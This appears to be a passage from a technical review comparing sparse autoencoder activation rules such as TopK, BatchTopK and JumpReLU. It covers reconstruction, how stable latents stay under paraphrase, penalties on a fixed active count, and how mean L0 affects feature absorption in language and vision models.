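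This test was extreme, because an ordinary SAE adds no noise and even the smallest noise tested was at least 80 times the typical gap between the lowest score that TopK keeps and the highest that it drops. Those gaps were small partly because the SAEs activated an eighth of the dictionary on every token, a much larger share than usual.

The noise-free row matters more to the argument for variable counts. With the same average of 256 active latents, BatchTopK left 4.9% of the variance unexplained and TopK left 10.0%. This gap is much larger than in most published comparisons. However, about three-quarters of the TopK SAE's latents were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all latents were used equally. BatchTopK may therefore have done better because it made better use of the dictionary, rather than because it gave each token a suitable count.

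Small details of the code may also contribute. Baker and Li trained two versions of a TopK SAE with the same objective, which included a penalty on squared values. The versions still differed by 0.018 in explained variance because they initialized the decoder weights and handled their gradients differently. Many of the differences between mechanisms in earlier experiments are smaller than this.

### Latents that disappear when the wording changes

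A latent is easier to interpret if it stays active when a text is paraphrased. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents do this in TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked the results by hand. They measured each latent's sensitivity, which is how often a latent active on the original text was also active on the paraphrase.

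The SAEs covered every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. Averaged over the dictionary sizes, the sensitivity of rare latents (those active on between 0.5% and 5% of a large sample of activations) fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 59.1% at $k = 64$ and 49.7% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made a difference of only about 2 points. In a separate comparison of two SAEs, latents active on at least half of the sample had a sensitivity above 95% in both.

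Raising $k$ narrows the gap between the last score kept and the first score dropped. The gap was less than 0.01 for about 10% of texts at $k = 32$ and 54% at $k = 128$. Latents with scores closer to the cut-off were also more likely to become inactive on the paraphrase. Of the eighth of latents closest to the cut-off, 94% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of the eighth farthest from it.

There are possible causes other than competition between latents. TopK also drops a latent whose score falls to zero or below, and Huang and colleagues note that the $k$-th largest score is often negative when $k$ is large. A larger $k$ also admits weaker latents, which a change of wording would disturb more easily. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before measuring sensitivity, although the SAEs had learned to reconstruct single tokens. An average probably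 contains more weak patterns than a single token does, so more latents may score close to the cut-off.

An extra loss partly fixed the problem. If a latent is active on the original text, the loss pushes its score on the paraphrase above those of the competitors just below the cut-off. On 856 texts not used to choose the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. It didn't help on Gemma 2 9B, where fewer latents scored near the cut-off. Widening the gap at the cut-off for every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less stable.

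In principle, a threshold would remove one cause of the problem. Suppose that a paraphrase of token C raises latent 4's score from 1.5 to 1.9 and changes nothing else. TopK with $k = 2$ then keeps latents 2 and 4 and drops latent 3, although latent 3's score is still 1.8. With a fixed threshold of 1.2, all three latents are active before and after. In JumpReLU, and in BatchTopK once a threshold replaces its batch rule, a change in one latent's score doesn't affect whether the others are active. In AdaptiveK and SoftSAE it can, because they still rank latents against one another, and in sparsemax and Top-AFA it can move the cut-off for the rest.

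This is an inference, because no matched test has compared the mechanisms on paraphrases. The closest matched evidence is the noise experiment, where JumpReLU's sets of latents were much more consistent than TopK's.

A threshold wouldn't prevent every disappearance, since a latent's own score can still fall below it. Huang and colleagues checked a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope and found that, among the 10% of active latents closest to their thresholds, 62% disappeared, compared with 1.5% among the 10% farthest away. Their figures imply that about 24% of all active latents disappeared, against about 51% for the TopK SAE with $k = 128$. But the JumpReLU SAE had about half as many active latents and came from a different language model with far more training data, so the lower loss can't be attributed to the threshold.

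### Penalties that make a fixed count less rigid

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, kept TopK's fixed count but added penalties on the scores before selection. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on three vision models' embeddings of two photograph collections, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128.

Their first penalty is the sum of the positive scores that TopK discards. It pushes a latent toward zero on images where it isn't among the strongest, but puts no pressure on the values that TopK keeps. It therefore avoids the direct shrinkage of an ordinary L1 penalty. The second penalty applies to all the positive scores $a_i$:

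$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

The square of this ratio is a common estimate of how many latents carry most of the activation. It equals 4 for four equal scores and 1 for a single score. For tokens A, B and C, it is 1.3, 2.4 and 4.2. So a TopK SAE can spread its activation over different numbers of latents even though its active count never changes.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selected for at least one image in the batch. Otherwise, a latent could be penalised without receiving an opposing gradient from the reconstruction loss. On CLIP embeddings with $k = 32$, removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents under the first penalty from 40 to 2,514.

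The first penalty made latents more coherent in all 18 combinations of model, photographs and $k$, as measured by the similarity of the images that activate a latent, and it hardly changed reconstruction. The gain often offset the coherence lost by doubling $k$. In five of the six combinations of model and photographs, a penalised SAE with $k = 64$ had more coherent latents than an ordinary one with $k = 32$ and reconstructed better.

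The second penalty improved coherence less but made the choice of $k$ less critical. When Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer latents at test time than in training, an SAE trained with this penalty lost less accuracy than an ordinary TopK SAE. When they kept more, its error stayed almost flat, while the ordinary SAE's error rose.

These results suggest that a fixed count isn't the cause of every weakness of TopK. If most of an image's activation is in a few latents, the other active latents have small values and do little harm. But every input still has $k$ active latents, so the penalties don't make the count a measure of complexity. The experiments covered only vision models and didn't include BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Jacquier and colleagues also chose each penalty's weight to give the most coherent latents, so the penalised SAEs had some tuning that the baseline lacked.

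### Does the count vary correctly?

The number of active latents can vary across tokens without being higher on the tokens that need more. In the running example, tokens A, B and C can average two latents each in several ways. In the table, each token keeps its strongest scores, and the assumptions are the same as before.

| Counts on A, B, C | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3.16 |
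| 1, 2 and 3 in random order (average) | 4.81 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6.36 |

Varying the number of active latents at random is worse than keeping it fixed. When latents don't overlap, each additional latent on a token reduces the error by less than the one before, because the strongest come first. Moving a latent from one token to another therefore usually raises the first token's error by more than it lowers the second's, unless the second token takes more latents to reconstruct well.

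BatchTopK's counts vary widely. If this variation were unrelated to how many latents each token needs, BatchTopK should reconstruct worse than TopK at the same mean L0. It usually reconstructs better, so its extra latents probably go mostly to tokens where they reduce the error. This inference is uncertain because the two rules also train different dictionaries. The same reasoning fits AdaptiveK, where a wider range of $k$ brought no clear gain at an equal average, as one would expect if text complexity is only loosely related to how many latents a token needs.

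A researcher could test this by recording the number of active latents a trained SAE uses on each token, shuffling these counts between tokens, and keeping that many of the strongest latents on each token. With the dictionary held constant, the rise in error would show how much the original assignment of counts reduced error. The researcher would also need to divide each token's error by the squared length of its activation vector. Long vectors get more latents under L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, and they also contribute more squared error, so without this division, counts that tracked only length could appear useful.

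Even then, a count that suits reconstruction need not equal the number of patterns in a token. Few independent tests have checked whether the two match. The best evidence comes from Hindupur and colleagues' artificial clusters, where the mean count rose with the dimension of the cluster under several mechanisms. For real language models, the evidence is mostly the low counts on the start-of-text token. There seem to be no tests that relate the count to token frequency, position or local dimension while holding vector length constant. Lubana and colleagues found that dimension rises with position in a text, so a count that tracks dimension should rise with position too.

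SynthSAEBench could provide a cleaner test, because the number of patterns in each vector is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare an SAE's average number of active latents with the true average number of patterns. Comparing the counts for each vector would show whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK activates more latents when more patterns are present. The counts couldn't match exactly, because the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are patterns, but they could still be correlated.

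### A wrong mean L0 harms the latents under any mechanism

Varying the count doesn't help much if the average is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues explain absorption with patterns such as "pig" and "mammal", where the first implies the second. Suppose every mammal adds a unit vector to the activation vector, every pig also adds a second unit vector at right angles to the first, and half of the mammals are pigs.

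A correct dictionary has one latent for mammals and one for pigs, and needs an average of 1.5 active latents on these tokens. If the budget allows only one per token, the SAE must leave out one of the two directions on every pig, for an average squared error of 0.5. A wrong dictionary with one latent for mammals that aren't pigs and another that combines the two directions for pigs needs only one active latent per token and has zero error.

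A variable count helps only when the mean is high enough. At a mean of 1.5, BatchTopK can use one latent on other mammals and two on pigs, which TopK can't do with any single $k$. At 1.25, the correct dictionary has an average error of 0.25 even with a variable count, while the wrong one still has none. Even at a mean of 1.5, some incentive to learn the wrong dictionary remains, because it reconstructs equally well with half an activation fewer per token. JumpReLU's penalty rewards that reduction directly, and BatchTopK can use the freed activations on other tokens.

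*Sparse but Wrong*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, showed this kind of damage in toy models, where BatchTopK SAEs mixed correlated patterns when their mean L0 was too low. Their SynthSAEBench results extend the point to several mechanisms. A higher mean L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so latents caught more occurrences of their patterns but also activated more often when those patterns were absent. A classifier trained with the correct answers reached an F1 of 0.974, which shows that the patterns could be detected, but no SAE came close at any mean L0.

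The best mean L0 also depends on the dictionary. The vectors in SynthSAEBench contain 34 patterns on average, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a mean L0 of 25 for their later experiments because it seemed to suit most of the SAEs. An SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 patterns has no separate latent for many of the patterns present. In a real language model, researchers know neither the number of patterns per token nor the share that a given dictionary covers.

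The mean number of active latents can matter more than the mechanism. In the SoftSAE experiments on Gemma 2 2B, raising the target mean from 20 to 160 reduced absorption by at least 0.195 for each of TopK, BatchTopK and SoftSAE. The three methods differed by no more than 0.062 at either target.
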